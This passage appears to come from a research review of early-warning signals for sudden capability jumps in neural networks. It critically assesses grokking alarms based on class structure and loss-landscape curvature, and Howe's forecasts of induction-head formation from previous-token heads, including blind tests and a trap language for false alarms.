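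The lead disappeared when the networks had more training data. It was 3,400 steps with 20 percent of the table, 500 with 30 percent, −500 with 40 percent and zero with 50 percent. Golwala concludes that the representation and the behavior change at almost the same time when data is plentiful. A simpler explanation is that the alarm cannot go off until it has its baseline at step 3,000, and the networks with 40 and 50 percent of the data grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100.

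Held-out accuracy may warn of the change nearly as early as the ratio does. In a separate test with five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was between 31 and 37 percent in three runs and 99.3 percent in another, compared with about 1 percent by chance. Since the event was defined as 95 percent accuracy, much of the alarm's lead time may fall in the period when accuracy was already rising. A fair comparison would include an alarm set at, for example, 10 percent held-out accuracy.

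When Golwala cut weight decay to a tenth at the time of the alarm, the average grokking step across three runs rose from 5,567 to 16,267. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented grokking within 20,000 steps in two of three runs. The class structure at the time of the alarm therefore did not determine when the network would generalize, or whether it would do so within 20,000 steps.

### Curvature of the loss landscape

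Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal that needs no held-out labels. It starts from the current parameters and takes one gradient step on a small batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order. If the gradient were the same everywhere, both orders would lead to the same place. The commutator defect measures how far apart they end:

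D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the parameters after the two orders, η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients. The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value.

Xu tested the signal on two tasks besides modular arithmetic. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In the other task, it tracks the nesting depth of brackets. Among runs that grokked, the alarm preceded grokking in 11 of 12 on SCAN, missing the other, and in all 15 on brackets. Some alarms came very early, up to 112,000 steps before grokking.

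Those lead times are long mainly because the alarm comes early whatever happens later. On SCAN, it came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. The table shows three bracket runs with the same learning rate but different random seeds.

| Seed | Alarm | First reaches 95% accuracy | Stays at 98% for three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
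| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |

The alarm came at the same step in all three runs, so it could not predict which would grok first. The lead also depends heavily on the definition of grokking. Xu uses the stricter definition for the main results, which raises the average lead from 800 to about 4,700 steps without changing the alarm.

Xu also finds that the lead grows slightly more than proportionally with the time to grokking, and suggests that this is a universal property of the transition. An alarm at a fixed step would produce the same pattern. If the alarm always came at step 1,000, a run that grokked at step 10,000 would take five times as long to grok as one that grokked at step 2,000, but its lead would be nine times as long (9,000 steps rather than 1,000).

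The evidence on false alarms is also weak. Xu reports none, on the grounds that none of the six runs without weight decay grokked. But a false alarm is a run in which D crosses the threshold and the model never groks, so the absence of grokking doesn't rule one out. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, more than the tenfold increase needed to trigger the alarm.

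Xu's interventions give some evidence that the curvature matters. On the bracket task, a push that increased D cut the time to grokking by about half. The same kind of push had no effect in modular arithmetic and prevented grokking on SCAN. Removing the part of the gradient outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This effect may not be specific to curvature, since removing much of the gradient could slow any kind of learning.

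### How warning signals fail under stricter tests

Howe applied the stricter standard to 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. A forecaster that combined several internal measurements had a median lead time of 10,400 steps on ordinary digit runs, about 60 percent of the delay before generalization. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure.

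The overall size of the weights tracks training progress well in ordinary runs, but some interventions hold it fixed. When Howe changed the training method in this way, a forecaster that used weight size lost all of its advance warning. The combined forecaster also failed because it relied on weight size to suppress false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network represented still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning but was more prone to false alarms.

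The modular arithmetic runs are the clearest evidence that early structure can form without a jump in behavior. Some networks developed the complete structure but could not generalize. These networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their jump, and no forecaster kept false alarms below 5 percent. Another signal, based on a spectrum and computed without labels, initially gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test. Howe found that it had mostly detected the change in training method.

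### Forecasting induction heads

Induction is a better case for forecasting because researchers know how it works. To continue "A B … A" with B, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at B that the preceding token was A. The appearance of a previous-token head during training is therefore a natural warning signal that induction may follow.

Part of the timing is predictable before training even begins. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of updates U after which induction heads begin to form:

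U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed dates, converted to numbers of training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But the formula gives the same date for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why one random seed is earlier than another.

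To address that remaining variation, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token influences the next and some passages repeat. The event to be predicted was an advantage of at least 2 nats (a unit of log probability) on repeated passages in two consecutive evaluations. The warning was issued when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction, because ten saw only text without repetition and five had only one layer.

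The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rank correlation between alarm and event times was 0.977, and alarms came a median of 975 steps before the event, or about 15 percent of the time to the event. A rule based on training loss, whose threshold Howe chose after seeing the results, had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it detected the jump when it was already in progress. The slight improvement in copying before the jump did not usefully predict when the jump would happen (correlation −0.03).

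Howe used half of the runs to set a 300-step window for the event, starting 825 steps after the alarm. The window contained the event in all 15 of the other runs. This predicts the event better than using the average date, since the events ranged over 1,750 steps. Two blind tests used the same window on new settings, and a third used a rule based on proportions instead of a fixed number of steps.

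| Test | What changed | Events inside the window | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining runs | Random seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 975 steps |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |
| Third blind test | A new learning rate, with the proportional rule | 5 of 5 | none | – |

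Howe needed the proportional rule because the fixed delay depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the median alarm came 84 percent of the way to the event. Howe's final rule puts the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This rule is more general but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,000, the window runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, much wider than the original 300 steps. Howe has no confirmed explanation for the constant proportion.

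### The trap language

False alarms were unlikely in the original language because a previous-token head was useful only for repeated passages. Networks trained without repeated passages did not develop one. Howe then designed a trap language in which the next token also depends on the one before the current token. In this language, a previous-token head improves predictions even if nothing repeats.

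The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn induction, between steps 650 and 4,400. The previous-token head still formed in these networks, but they used it for something else.

Before these runs, Howe had specified a revised alarm that required both a previous-token head and measurable improvement on repeated passages at the same evaluation. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked networks. In ten networks that could learn induction, the order of the alarms matched the order in which the networks learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Improvement on repeated passages was also unreliable alone, because it briefly gave a premature signal in two of those ten.

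Evidence from public language models supports the order of events but can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head had formed by the 1-billion-token checkpoint, when the model had no advantage yet on repeated passages. Howe examined five sets of Pythia checkpoints and found that induction appeared at the same checkpoint in each, as expected for models that share batch and sequence sizes.

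This is the strongest evidence that early structure can warn of a jump, but it concerns one ability with a known precursor, and false-alarm rates were measured only in tiny networks. For most abilities, nobody knows which component to watch. A developer who trains one large model also lacks comparable runs for calibrating the delay between precursor and jump, and versions with the ability blocked for measuring false alarms. Smaller versions trained on data without the relevant examples could provide some of this information, if the delays carry over to the large model.

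### Whether redistribution comes first

Redistribution changes a representation that already exists, so it often comes too late to warn of the behavior that the representation supports. It can still be a useful warning if the behavior lags behind the representation, as in grokking, or if the model later loses or changes an ability.

Some redistribution happens before grokking. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the outputs came to depend on fewer directions before the networks generalized, though the Fourier solution had improved even earlier. But He et al. find that weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies while the test loss is already falling, and much of the compression in the weights comes after grokking.

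Concentration can also occur without a jump. One network trained by Truong and colleagues reached low spectral entropy but never generalized, so an alarm based on low entropy would have been false.

Xu tested spread more directly by measuring how much of the weights' path lay along a single direction. In one run on the bracket task, that share peaked near 87 percent at step 600 and then fell to about 52 percent. The peak came 2,300 steps before grokking under the strict definition, but at the same step as grokking under the looser definition of 95 percent accuracy. On SCAN, the path was still becoming more concentrated when the networks grokked. Whether the peak comes before grokking therefore depends on the task and on how grokking is defined. Even when the path spreads over more directions, the network may not be using more features.

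In the toy model of superposition, redistribution is part of the jump, because the stored features move as a new one enters. In the knowledge-graph experiment, top-k energy fell late, after most of the gain in accuracy, and no further jump followed during the run.

Using changes in attention heads to predict sudden behavioral change would cause many false alarms, because heads in Pythia-160M lost and gained functions while performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. These changes might be more useful for warning that a model is about to lose an ability. Howe found that Pythia-70M partly lost induction late in training, with the score of its best induction head falling from 0.93 to 0.36. Researchers could test this idea by checking whether heads changed roles before the loss, and how often similar changes occurred in models that kept the ability.
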